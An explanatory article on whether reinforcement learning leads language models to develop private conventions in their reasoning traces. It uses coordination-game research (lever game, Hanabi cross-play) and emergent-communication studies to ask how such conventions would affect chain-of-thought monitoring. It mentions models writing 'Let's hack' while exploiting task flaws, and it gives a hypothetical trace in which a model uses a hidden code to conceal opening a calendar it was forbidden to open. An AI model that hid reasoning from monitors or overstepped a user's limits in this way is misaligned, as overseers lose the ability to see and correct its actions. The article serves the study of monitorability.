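# Private conventions in reasoning traces under reinforcement learning

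## Reasoning traces, reinforcement learning and private conventions

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a large language model writes before its final answer. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train many models to write long traces. The model attempts a problem many times, and each update makes whatever it did on the high-scoring attempts more likely. Most traces read like a person's working notes, but some do not. One possible reason is that the training produces private conventions, meaning arbitrary usages that work for the model that learned them but that outsiders cannot follow. The question here is whether it does, and how anyone could tell. Researchers have studied a similar question for longer in cooperative games, where agents that train together settle on arbitrary signals and then fail with new partners.

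A few lines from OpenAI's GPT-5 show what "hard to read" can mean. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found them while testing the model, and *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reprints them. The model writes "But forging above", followed by stray quotation marks, and then "Ear illusions." Two lines later it turns to the final steps of its code in ordinary English. The six lines are too little text to tell whether "Ear illusions" stood for something in the model's working.

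### How a model writes a trace, and what training rewards

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the network takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it draws one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A reasoning model generates a trace from the prompt in this way, then generates the answer from the prompt and the trace. If x is the prompt, z the trace and y the answer, the model draws z with probability π(z | x) and then y with probability π(y | x, z), where π stands for the model's probabilities.

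The answer therefore depends on the trace, and on hard problems it has to. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, each step sends information upward through a fixed stack of layers. The top layers' results can reach the bottom layers only as a written token, which the next step reads. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers from AI companies, research groups and government, therefore describes the trace as working memory. Any long enough chain of consecutive computations has to pass through the trace at some point.

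What the model writes into that memory depends on its training, and the stages of training reward different things. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of mostly human text, and every update raises the probability of the token that came next. This gives the model a strong tendency to write as people do, which Korbak and colleagues call a "natural language prior".

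Supervised fine-tuning applies the same rule to a smaller set of demonstrations, each with a prompt, a trace and an answer. The loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the demonstrated text. A token adds about 0.7 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.5, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. The loss covers the trace as well as the answer, so a model that switched to its own vocabulary would have a higher loss at every token where the demonstration used an ordinary word.

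Reinforcement learning with verifiable reward, or RLVR, does without demonstrations. The model writes its own trace and answer, and a program checks the answer, for instance against the known solution of a maths problem. In the simple version that Sullivan and Koller analyse, a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Training then pushes up the average probability of the correct answer, which is

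π(y | x) = Σ_z π(y | x, z) · π(z | x)

with the sum running over every trace the model might write. A trace enters this formula only through how likely the model is to write it and how often it leads to the right y. Two traces that succeed equally often are worth the same, even if one is lucid English and the other is full of ear illusions.

Korbak and colleagues compare the trace in this kind of training to the activations, the numbers inside the network. Nobody grades activations directly, and they change only through what they contribute to a rewarded answer. In the older method, pretraining followed by learning from human ratings, nearly all the training signal came from text that people had written or judged. In real training runs, developers may also score the style of the final answer or the length of the trace. Reinforcement learning also starts from a pretrained model, so the first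 traces are in ordinary language and will stay that way unless something moves them away from it.

### What makes a usage a convention

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of convention in his 1969 book *Convention*. Lewis starts from coordination problems, situations in which people gain by fitting their actions together and can do so in more than one way. For example, two drivers who meet on a road pass safely if both keep to the right or both keep to the left, but they collide if one keeps right and the other keeps left.

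Under Lewis's full definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes, a regularity in how members of a group behave in a recurring situation is a convention if the following conditions hold and are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Everyone conforms to the regularity and expects the others to conform. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. Everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do. Finally, there is another, incompatible regularity that everyone would have preferred all to follow if at least all but one had followed it.

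The clause about the other regularity means that conventions are arbitrary. Everybody sleeps, but sleeping is not a convention, because no other practice would do the same job. Driving on the right is a convention, since driving on the left would work as well, and a visitor who understood cars and collisions perfectly but knew nothing of local history could not deduce which side to take. Words are arbitrary in the same way. In the example from PhilPapers' *linguistic convention*, the sounds that mean "the cat is on the mat" in English could just as well have meant that the ship is sinking. An intelligent outsider cannot recover a convention by thinking harder about the task, so conventions in a trace would be a different problem from mere untidiness.

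Lewis's requirement of common knowledge is hard to apply to a neural network, but an objection that the philosopher Tyler Burge raised in 1975 makes it easier to extend the idea of convention to one. Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, on religious grounds, that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their language is still conventional because it arose by historical accident and they could have learned, with comparable effort, a different language that served roughly the same purpose. Neither condition depends on what the speakers believe, and both apply to a training run. The accidents are the run's random choices, and the alternative is whatever usage another run might have reached.

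In reasoning traces, a convention is a shared way of doing or saying something that works because both sides follow it, though another way would have worked as well. It is private if only the model or group of models that learned it can use or read it. Both sides may be the same model at different times, since a model reads back what it has written. This stretches Lewis's account, in which conventions are social, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Henri Poincaré and Rudolf Carnap seem to have thought a lone thinker could adopt a convention too.

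### Four kinds of strange text

A trace can look odd without containing any convention. Suppose a model has to find a day for a meeting. It has worked out that Tuesday won't work because Ana is away, and that it should check Wednesday next.

A model might write "Tue no, Ana out, chk Wed" in its reasoning trace. This is shorthand, meaning abbreviated writing that a competent outsider can still work out from context. A line counts as shorthand, however awkward, if a reader who knows the task but has never seen the model's other traces can understand it.

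Or it might write "marble Tue, lantern Wed", always using "marble" for an option it has ruled out and "lantern" for the next one to try. An outsider couldn't interpret this line, even with expert knowledge of scheduling. That alone is weak evidence of a private convention, because an outsider couldn't interpret gibberish either. The evidence is stronger if the model also relies on the words, so that swapping "marble" and "lantern" in the middle of a trace makes it book the wrong day. A second model from a separate training run should get little from the line, or should use other words for the same purpose. Researchers who study cooperative games use an equivalent test called cross-play, in which they pair agents from separate training runs.

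Private conventions can look like ordinary language. Sullivan and Koller print a trace from a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, after reinforcement learning on school-level maths problems. In it, the model writes about the cost of a dog, which the problem never gives, when the relevant quantity is the cost of grooming the dog. They interpret this as a change in what the model's words refer to, but it could also be a slip. One trace isn't enough to distinguish the two. If this were a convention, the same substitution would appear in many traces, and the arithmetic would be correct because of it.

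A deliberately hidden code is meant to keep information from an overseer. Suppose the user has forbidden the model to open Ana's private calendar, and the trace reads "Wednesday looks kindly, kindly free", where the doubled word records that the model opened it anyway. An experimenter can test for such a code by varying the oversight. A code should appear where plain writing would get the model caught and disappear elsewhere, whereas a convention that arose as a by-product of training should appear whether or not anyone is watching, and should carry harmless information as readily as incriminating information. This is the hardest of the tests to run, because a model may guess that someone is watching even when told otherwise, and because a good code looks like normal prose. Korbak and colleagues listed whether models can obscure their reasoning on purpose as an open question.

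Finally, the model might write "Tue of of vantage Wed the" without the words contributing anything to its answer. If the model does just as well over many attempts with the words deleted, they weren't needed. But deletion also removes computing time, because every token gives the network one more step of computation. Replacing the odd words with the same number of neutral ones is a cleaner test because it preserves that time. If accuracy falls after deletion but holds after replacement, the model needed the extra computation rather than those particular words.

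The border between shorthand and private convention is blurred because arbitrariness comes in degrees, as the philosophers Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman, and separately Cailin O'Connor, argue about human conventions. They argue that the degree depends partly on how likely a solution was to emerge in the first place. "Chk" for "check" is only slightly arbitrary, while "marble" for "ruled out" is almost wholly so. A notation that a model makes up for one puzzle can lie anywhere in between. One example is the card-puzzle trace of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which became "incomprehensible" according to a description quoted by the software company NashTech. A forum writer in *the slogan strikes again* considers the same trace readable once one has learned the notation. Such a notation is shorthand if the reader can learn it from the trace and the rules of the puzzle, but it is much closer to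 a private convention if the reader needs a large sample of the model's other traces to decipher it.

### Legibility, faithfulness and oversight

Legibility is how well an outside reader can follow a trace. Faithfulness is whether the trace accurately reports what produced the answer. A trace can have either property without the other. If a prompt accidentally reveals that the answer is C, a model might choose C for that reason, then write a neat derivation that never mentions the giveaway. That trace is legible but unfaithful. A trace that reads "Marble Tue, lantern Wed" could be an exact record of the model's steps even though no one else can use it.

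One check on faithfulness is to alter a trace and see whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the trace may contribute little to computing the answer. The same kind of intervention exposes idle text. It doesn't measure legibility, since an unreadable trace can easily pass.

People who oversee models need what they usually call monitorability, a weaker requirement than perfect faithfulness. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines it as how well one can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) identifies legibility and coverage as two parts of monitorability that a language model can score easily. Coverage is roughly how much of the reasoning behind the answer appears in the trace.

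Private conventions matter because reasoning traces can be used to monitor models, a use that Korbak and colleagues argued for in July 2025. A monitor, usually another language model, reads the trace and can flag signs of trouble before an action takes effect. Models that exploited flaws in their tasks have written things like "Let's hack" in their traces. The paper gives two reasons to expect monitoring to work. On hard tasks, the model has to reason in the trace because it has nowhere else to hold a long calculation, and on easier tasks it tends to do so anyway. Neither reason guarantees that the trace will reveal every harmful action, and some of these actions may need little reasoning.

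The argument from hard tasks also has a gap, which Korbak and colleagues acknowledged. The structure of a transformer ensures that the information is in the trace, but not that anyone can decode it. Most monitoring would fail if tokens took on entirely different meanings. To argue that traces would stay readable, they relied on the natural language prior from pretraining, which they said might weaken as outcome-based reinforcement learning is scaled up.

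In later experiments, reported in *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read traces did better than monitors that saw only actions, and leading models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that, based on the AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models, many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more capable.

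OpenAI bases its prediction on two indirect measures, how well a model reasons without a trace and how far it can control what its trace contains. Neither measures readability. A model that hardly needs its trace may still write it in plain English. When a model uses a private convention, it depends on the trace but the monitor cannot read it.

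## How agents trained together settle on arbitrary conventions

A private convention can form in a game without language. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. Nine of the levers are worth 1.0 if both players pull the same one, and the tenth is worth 0.9. If the players pull different levers, they score nothing. The levers have no labels, so the players can't agree beforehand on "the third from the left".

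Developers usually train agents for such games by self-play, in which agents practise with copies of themselves or with the same partners throughout. Suppose both players start out pulling levers almost at random, but player 2 happens to pull lever 4 with probability 0.12 and each of the others with probability 0.098. Player 1's expected reward is then 0.12 for lever 4, 0.098 for any other lever worth 1.0, and 0.088 for the lever worth 0.9. Training makes player 1 pull lever 4 more often, which makes lever 4 more valuable to player 2, until both players pull it every time and score 1.0. If player 2 had happened to favour lever 7 at the start, they would have settled on that lever instead.

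Players from separate training runs usually fail to coordinate. Each run settles on one of nine equally good levers, so players from two runs choose the same lever about one time in nine, and their expected score is 1/9, or 0.11. When Hu and colleagues ran the game with 30 random seeds, self-play agents scored 1.0 with their training partners but failed with agents from other runs.

Two strangers who both think this through should pull the 0.9 lever. It pays slightly less, but there is only one, so they can both pick it without having met. It is also the only lever that an algorithm maximizing the score of a team trained together would never choose. The best choice depends on who the stranger is, though. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that the best response to a population of self-play agents is to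 pick a 1.0 lever at random, because those agents never pull the 0.9 lever. If a share s of strangers would pull the 0.9 lever and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine, the 0.9 lever pays 0.9s on average and any other lever pays (1 − s)/9. The 0.9 lever is therefore the better choice when s is above about 11%.

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of training agents separately so that they cooperate well at their first meeting. Real strangers can often rely on shared labels. For example, two people who lose each other in New York can each go to a famous landmark because both know its name and reputation. Hu and colleagues deliberately leave such labels out of the lever game. Human language is full of them, so coordination is harder in the lever game than in most text.

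### Self-play and cross-play scores

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions given what it has seen so far. In a two-player game where the agents have policies π₁ and π₂, J(π₁, π₂) is the total reward they can expect when they play together. The goal of self-play training is to find the pair of policies that maximizes J(π₁, π₂).

Now suppose researchers repeat the training n times, and that run a produces the pair π₁ᵃ and π₂ᵃ. The average self-play score is

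SP = (1/n) Σₐ J(π₁ᵃ, π₂ᵃ)

and the average cross-play score, which pairs agents from different runs, is

XP = (1/(n(n − 1))) Σ_{a≠b} J(π₁ᵃ, π₂ᵇ).

If the scores are arranged in a square grid with one row and one column per training run, the self-play score (SP) is the average of the diagonal and the cross-play score (XP) is the average of all the other cells. In the lever game, SP is 1.0 and XP is about 0.11. Treutlein and colleagues give the example of robots that avoid collisions by swerving left or right. Self-play would produce robots that never crash with partners from their own run but crash half the time with robots from other runs.

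A large gap between the scores suggests, but doesn't prove, that the agents rely on conventions. An agent may also play badly with a stranger because the stranger leads it into situations that never came up in training. The gap went largely unnoticed in chess, Go and poker because optimal strategies are interchangeable in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. An agent in such a game doesn't need to know which optimal strategy its opponent has learned.

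### Hint conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. The cards come in five colours and five ranks, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in rank order, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can play a card, discard one, or use one of a limited supply of hints to point out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a partner's hand. The team loses a life whenever a player plays a card out of order, and losing three lives ends the game.

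Hints that only state facts are rarely enough to win, so good teams give them extra meaning. *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which "green" also means that the partner's rightmost card is safe to play. Another team could use "yellow" for the same message and do just as well. If players from the two teams were paired, they would misread each other's hints.

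Hu and colleagues found conventions like this in agents they trained with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the leading reinforcement learning method for the game. One agent hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard its first card. An agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. Nothing in the rules favours either reading, since swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged.

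Twelve SAD agents, trained with four network designs and three seeds for each, averaged 23.97 points out of 25 when paired with themselves (self-play) and 2.52 when paired with each other (cross-play). Leaving out the worst agent raised the cross-play score only to 3.02. The different network designs may explain some of the failure, but not most of it. Muglich and colleagues tested thirteen SAD agents that differed only in their seeds, and these scored 23.97 in self-play and 6.26 in cross-play.

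Hu and colleagues also trained agents with an additional task, predicting whether each of their own cards was playable, discardable or unknown. These agents averaged 24.09 in self-play, hardly better than the others, but 17.65 in cross-play. The additional task tied their play more closely to facts about the cards. Someone who looked only at the self-play scores could not have known that one group's conventions were much more private than the other's.

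Agents that cooperate well with similarly trained agents may still be hard for people to follow. Hu and colleagues had twenty members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts, play with a self-play agent that scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed. With the club members it averaged 9.15, and the teams lost all three lives in 85% of games. The players' lack of expertise can't fully explain the low score, because they averaged 15.75 with an agent trained by other-play, the paper's remedy for arbitrary conventions. So agents from separate runs may share habits that come from their common training method, and a good cross-play score among them doesn't guarantee that people can cooperate with them.

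Human players have arbitrary conventions too. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) draws on 101,096 two-player Hanabi games from the website hanab.live, all played according to the H-group conventions, a set of strategies that players designed by hand. A newcomer couldn't deduce these conventions from the game's rules but can learn them, so they are arbitrary but not private. Players also mix and adapt them within a game.

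A reader can sometimes also learn to decode a private convention. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI, recommended letting an agent observe ten games between its new teammates before it joins them. Muglich and colleagues instead trained a network to predict a player's hidden cards from the course of the game. After training on games by up to twelve agents, the network did nearly as well on an agent it had never seen as a network trained on that agent's own games. The SAD agents' hints mostly conveyed what to do with a card, such as play it or discard it, rather than exactly which card it was. Their conventions were opaque to an untrained partner, but they were regular enough across runs for a trained one to learn.

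### Plotting how one player responds to the other

Scores can show that two agents misunderstand each other, but not what either one means by a hint. To find out, Hu and colleagues had each agent play 1,000 games with itself and computed P(aₜⁱ | aₜ₋₁ʲ), the probability of player i's action on turn t given the action its partner, player j, took on the turn before.

They plot these probabilities as a grid. Each row is a hint (one of five colours or five ranks), and each column is a response (discarding or playing the card in one of five positions). If an agent nearly always plays its second card after a blue hint, the blue row has one strong cell and the rest of the row is faint.

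The colour rows give the clearest evidence of conventions. Because the rules treat all colours alike, an agent that responds very differently to blue and green, averaged over many games, must have given those colours different meanings in training. A strong cell in a rank row is weaker evidence of a convention. After a hint that a card is a 1, for instance, playing it is often sensible at the start of a game, and agents from separate runs could work that out independently.

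Hu and colleagues compared the grid of the SAD agent with the best cross-play score to that of its worst partner, and the two agents' responses differed widely. Each agent generated its grid by playing with itself, so the comparison reveals their conflicting conventions without requiring them to play together. However, the grid averages over every situation in a game, so it can obscure a convention that applies only in some situations, such as when the deck is nearly empty. It also covers only responses to the previous turn and needs a small set of actions. Applying it to a language model would require first grouping the tens of thousands of tokens the model chooses among.

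### Agents that start without a language

In Hanabi, the game supplies the hints and the agents only add meanings to them. Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, had agents build the vocabulary as well. Their agents were particles moving around a simulated flat surface with coloured landmarks. Each had a private goal, such as getting the blue agent to go to the red landmark, and could send one of up to twenty initially meaningless symbols at each step. Each agent also saw the surface from its own randomly rotated viewpoint, so "top left" would have meant different things to different agents.

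All agents used the same policy and shared a single reward. They developed separate symbols for the landmark colours and the types of action, and when there were three agents, they also developed symbols for one another. Their average reward in testing was −0.39, compared with −0.92 for agents that couldn't communicate. They often sent the symbol for "go" first, because the listener could start moving before it heard where to go. When there was only one landmark, they developed no symbol for it, because there was nothing to distinguish it from.

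The agents kept to a small, consistent vocabulary partly because training penalised rare symbols more than common ones. Each use of symbol k added the negative term log(nₖ/(α + n − 1)) to the reward, where nₖ is how many times agents had already used the symbol, n is the count for all symbols and α is a constant. Common symbols therefore became more common, and the agents stopped using synonyms. The penalty determined how many symbols they used, but which symbol stood for which colour was still arbitrary.

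Mordatch and Abbeel could work out what the symbols meant, but they had at most twenty to decipher and could compare them with the agents' goals and movements. The printed exchanges are much easier to read than the agents' actual messages because the researchers replaced the symbols with words like "GOTO" and "RED-AGENT". They did not pair agents from separate runs or test whether an outsider could follow the raw symbols, and they left making the language compatible with human use to future work.

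### Agents that start from human language

Reasoning models begin with human language, so a closer comparison is reward training that starts from English. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) reports experiments of this kind using a referential game. A speaker sees two cartoon scenes and describes one, the target, to a listener, who sees both and must pick the target. Random guessing scores 0.5. The speaker was a small network by present standards, and most versions had learned to write English captions from about 10,000 scenes with human descriptions.

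The researchers then let the speaker and listener learn together, and they measured how often each speaker succeeded with that listener and with people. These are the scores on pairs of similar scenes:

| How the speaker learned | With its own listener | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, starting from meaningless symbols | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Human captions only | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Human captions, then reward | 0.82 | 0.62 |
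| Human captions, then reward, with a penalty for departing from the caption model | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Human captions and reward at the same time, with a low weight on captions | 0.94 | 0.71 |

The speaker that invented its own code did best with its listener, but people who tried to read the code did no better than chance. When the speaker started from English captions and then trained for reward, it gained 5 percentage points with its listener and lost 16 with people. This is an example of language drift, in which a model's language moves away from ordinary human usage during training.

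Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift. Structural drift damages grammar and fluency. One speaker produced "it is camping camping" and then repeated "camping" many more times. A separate language model gave that speaker's messages an average log-probability of −442, compared with about −9 for messages from the caption model. The score adds up over every word, so long repetitions make it worse, but the breakdown is also obvious from reading the messages. In semantic drift, words change what they refer to. One speaker used "tree" for the ground. Sullivan and Koller similarly suspect that "dog" came to mean the grooming of the dog in their maths trace.

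Pragmatic drift occurs when a person interprets a speaker's message differently than the speaker's listener agent does. It can occur even in good English, as Lazaridou and colleagues showed by limiting the speaker to captions that people had written for the target scene. When the only part of the speaker that training adjusted was its choice of caption, the speaker scored 0.88 with its own listener and 0.92 with people. When training could also adjust both agents' image-processing networks, the speaker scored 0.96 with its listener and 0.88 with people.

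In one game the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. A person could only guess which scene was meant, but the listener picked correctly. The researchers suggest that the sentence had come to mean something more specific, perhaps that Mike's hat was yellow or that the target image was darker, but they didn't establish which. People still succeeded 88% of the time in this experiment, so the private part of the communication was fairly small. But every sentence was fluent and accurate, so checking for grammar or truth would not have revealed it.

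### Training with a listener that does not adapt

People can sometimes understand the conventions that models learn from reward. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained models to shorten their descriptions over repeated rounds, as people do. For example, after arranging to meet a visitor "on the eighth floor patio of the computer science building", someone can later just say "on the patio". Earlier experiments they cite found that pairs of people settle on such expressions, which differ from pair to pair.

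Their speaker was based on Gemma-3-12B, an openly available Google model that handles images and text. It described one of four images to a second model, the listener, and the same images recurred over five blocks of rounds. Each time, the researchers sampled four descriptions and trained the speaker to prefer the shortest one that the listener understood. Only the speaker learned from these games. The listener had learned beforehand to match human-written descriptions to images.

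People could understand the shortened messages. Over a game about photographs, the speaker's messages to human listeners became 41% shorter while the success rate rose by about 15%. For tangrams, ambiguous figures built from simple geometric shapes, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the last repetition, people also responded faster to this speaker than to one trained on success alone, whose messages had grown longer. In tests with a model as the listener, training on message length alone reduced accuracy on photographs nearly to the level of chance.

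The listener probably explains the difference from Lazaridou's speakers. A listener that learns alongside the speaker can learn a private meaning for "Mike has a hat", but a fixed listener can't, so a description that strays too far from ordinary usage fails and earns no preference. Vaduguru and colleagues tested people who had followed the whole game and had seen the longer descriptions first. They didn't test whether someone who arrived for the last round could understand the short ones.

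Hua and colleagues trained models on human examples of this shortening, taken from television scripts, in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025). In some games, the models produced short, stable descriptions that the listener understood. In others, they kept repeating the opening message in full or gave a description too vague to single out the target.

### Conventions without any training

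Large language models can also form conventions within a single conversation, with no change to their weights. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen copies each picked one of ten letters. Each copy gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy saw its last five interactions in its prompt but was not told that it belonged to a group.

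The four models tested came from Meta's Llama family and Anthropic's Claude. With three of them, the whole group agreed on a letter by about the fifteenth round. The oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached consensus. The process resembles self-play in the lever game, but the agents adapt using their record of recent rounds instead of through training. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents that matched in their first interaction repeated their letter 99.4% of the time, while those that failed to match switched 97.3% of the time.

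The winning letter varied between runs, but some letters won more often, and these favourites differed between models. When the agents could use the whole alphabet, they always settled on A, because individual agents strongly preferred it from the start. The lever game rules out shared labels of this kind. Two separate groups that both settle on A can cooperate immediately, even though any other letter would have worked as well.

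More surprisingly, a group could have a preference that its members lacked. In the two-letter game, agents with no history picked Q and M about equally often, yet groups tended to settle on M. Testing only an individual agent's first choice would have missed this bias, which appeared by the third interaction. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M with probability 0.85, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q with probability only 0.45.

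Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that such conventions are spontaneous. They described the game to fourteen models, and most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. The models might therefore be reproducing material about such games from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg also say that the simulation code contains a rule that prunes an agent's options after a match, which would make agreement partly mechanical. In their *Reply* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that contamination can be a problem but maintain that groups of models can still organise themselves in ways that depend on the model. The dispute matters less for private conventions, because training on text about groups converging doesn't enable an agent to predict the arbitrary part,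 which of ten letters its own group will converge on.

An outsider could easily read these conventions and join in after watching a few rounds, because the agents' messages are single letters with nothing encoded in them. The researchers did not mix agents based on different models, though they name doing so as a next step.

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of people, pairs of OpenAI's GPT-5 copies, and mixed pairs. The partners took turns describing one of ten tangrams for the other to find, and each figure came up five times. Pairs of people improved from 81% correct to 93%, while their descriptions shrank from 20 words to 6. Pairs of GPT-5 copies improved from 56% to 99%, but still used 56 words per description at the end. Mixed pairs improved from 54% to only about 70%.

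The descriptions were in English. People tended to use analogies, such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 tended to list shapes and angles. To test whether this difference in style was the obstacle, Jones and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to use short analogies and shorten them over the game. Mixed pairs then used about as few words as human pairs and did slightly better than before, but were still much less accurate than human pairs. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners can build conventions only once they interpret the figures in compatible ways, as two copies of one model do from the start.

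These scores compare how well pairs cooperate, not how readable a finished convention is. In the mixed pairs, people also wrote descriptions for GPT-5, and GPT-5 was less likely to reuse a successful description with a human partner than with another copy of itself. Jones and colleagues did not test people on the descriptions that two copies of GPT-5 had settled on. That test would have shown whether people had trouble reading a convention or only had trouble building one with GPT-5.

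## The reasoning trace as a message from a model to itself

On a long problem, a reasoning model has to pass information to itself. It writes an intermediate result into the trace and reads it later, which is why Korbak and colleagues compare the trace to working memory. One can treat the writing and the reading as moves in a two-player cooperative game in which the same model plays both sides.

### Writer, reader and score

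Call the model that produces the trace the writer, w, and whatever uses the trace to produce an answer the reader, r. Given a prompt x, the writer produces the trace z with probability w(z | x). The reader sees both x and z and gives the answer y with probability r(y | x, z). If the correct answer y* earns 1 and any other answer earns 0, the pair's score is

J(w, r) = E[ Σ_z w(z | x) · r(y* | x, z) ]

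where E is the average over the problems. This is the expected reward that Sullivan and Koller analyse, except that they put one model in both roles and here the two may differ.

Ordinary training improves only J(w, w), the score of a model that reads its own traces. The simplest reinforcement learning update shows how. After a successful attempt, it raises the log-probability of everything the model wrote, which splits into two parts:

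log π(z, y | x) = log π(z | x) + log π(y | x, z)

Reinforcing a successful attempt makes the model more likely to write that trace again and to get that answer from it. If the model happened to use an odd word and interpret it correctly, a single success strengthens both habits, and the update involves no other reader. Self-play in the lever game works similarly.

Cross-reading measures J(w, r) for a different reader, such as a model from another training run or a person. It is the counterpart of cross-play, which Hu and colleagues describe as an easily measured proxy for whether a training method has potential with human partners. Cross-reading between runs could be a similar proxy for human readers, though the runs may share habits that people lack.

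The view of the trace as a message from a model to itself rests on argument rather than experiment. Sullivan and Koller come close to making this argument. They connect strange reasoning text to the language games of Mordatch and Abbeel and of Lazaridou and colleagues. They also had separately trained runs read one another's traces, which is a form of cross-play, though they don't call it that. But they relate their work to research on emergent communication, not to zero-shot coordination. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) links zero-shot coordination to Lewis's account of convention and to the study of how speakers mean more than they literally say, but the messages it considers are moves such as Hanabi hints.

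*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tests reasoning models as partners in coordination games. Two smaller models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini, scored lower in cross-play when they used more reasoning effort. The extra reasoning made them more likely to imagine a shared convention and assume that their partner would follow it. Larger models benefited from more effort in at least one test. In these games, a model uses its trace to think about its partner, which responds to the move that follows, whereas the trace itself is the message when a model writes to itself.

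### Twenty-four codes for four directions

Suppose a prompt describes a robot that starts facing north and makes a long series of turns, each a multiple of 90 degrees. The question is which way it faces at the end. The model works through the first half of the turns, writes the robot's heading as one word, and starts the second half from that word.

There are four headings and four words, "north", "east", "south" and "west". The model can assign a different word to each heading in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, or codes. One code gives every word its ordinary meaning, and another shifts each meaning one step clockwise, so "north" means east and "east" means south. If the writer and reader use the same code w, the final answer is always right, so J(w, w) is 1 for all 24 codes.

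Now suppose two training runs each produce a random code, and the model from one run reads a trace from the other. The writer's word is equally likely to mean any of the four headings to the reader, so the reader decodes it correctly one time in four. A wrong heading at the halfway point always leads to a wrong heading at the end, so J(w, r) is also 0.25 on average, the same as if the reader ignored the word and guessed.

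Individual pairs vary around that average. For any given writer's code, one of the reader's 24 possible codes matches it on all four headings, six match on two, eight on one, and nine on none.

Pretraining makes a random choice unlikely, because a model that has read human text already uses "north" for north. Suppose that each run independently keeps the ordinary meanings with probability 0.9 and otherwise chooses one of the 24 codes at random. Both runs keep the ordinary meanings with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and then the reader is always right. In the other 19% of cases at least one code is random, and the reader is right a quarter of the time. The expected score is

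0.81 × 1 + 0.19 × 0.25 = 0.8575

or about 0.86. If p is the probability of keeping the ordinary meanings, a reader from another run scores (1 + 3p²)/4. A reader who always takes the words in their English sense scores (1 + 3p)/4.

| Probability that a run keeps the ordinary meanings | Reads its own trace | Another run reads it | An English reader reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
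| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A model scores the same on its own traces in every row, so a developer who watched only the training reward couldn't tell the rows apart. In the middle rows, the English reader does better than another run because only the writer's code can have changed. At 0.9, an invented figure, a researcher who trained just two runs would see perfect cross-reading about four times in five, and might wrongly conclude that the training method never produces private codes.

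Pretraining gives all the runs the same starting point, whereas in the lever game the players' slight initial preferences differed from run to run. Suppose the pretrained reader takes "north" to mean north 97% of the time and each of the other headings 1% of the time. A writer that uses the word in its ordinary sense succeeds 97 times as often as one that uses it for east. Training therefore reinforces the ordinary sense in every run. All 24 codes would work equally well once learned, but pretraining breaks the symmetry between them by making one work from the start.

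The same reasoning suggests that private codes are most likely to appear for things that, unlike north, have no short name in English, such as a particular half-solved position in a puzzle or the third of five approaches a model has tried. If pretraining doesn't favour any label for such a thing, the choice is closer to the one in the top row of the table. A model may still avoid a private code by describing the thing in a full sentence. But if training also rewards short traces, it encourages the model to coin a label, and different runs may produce different ones.

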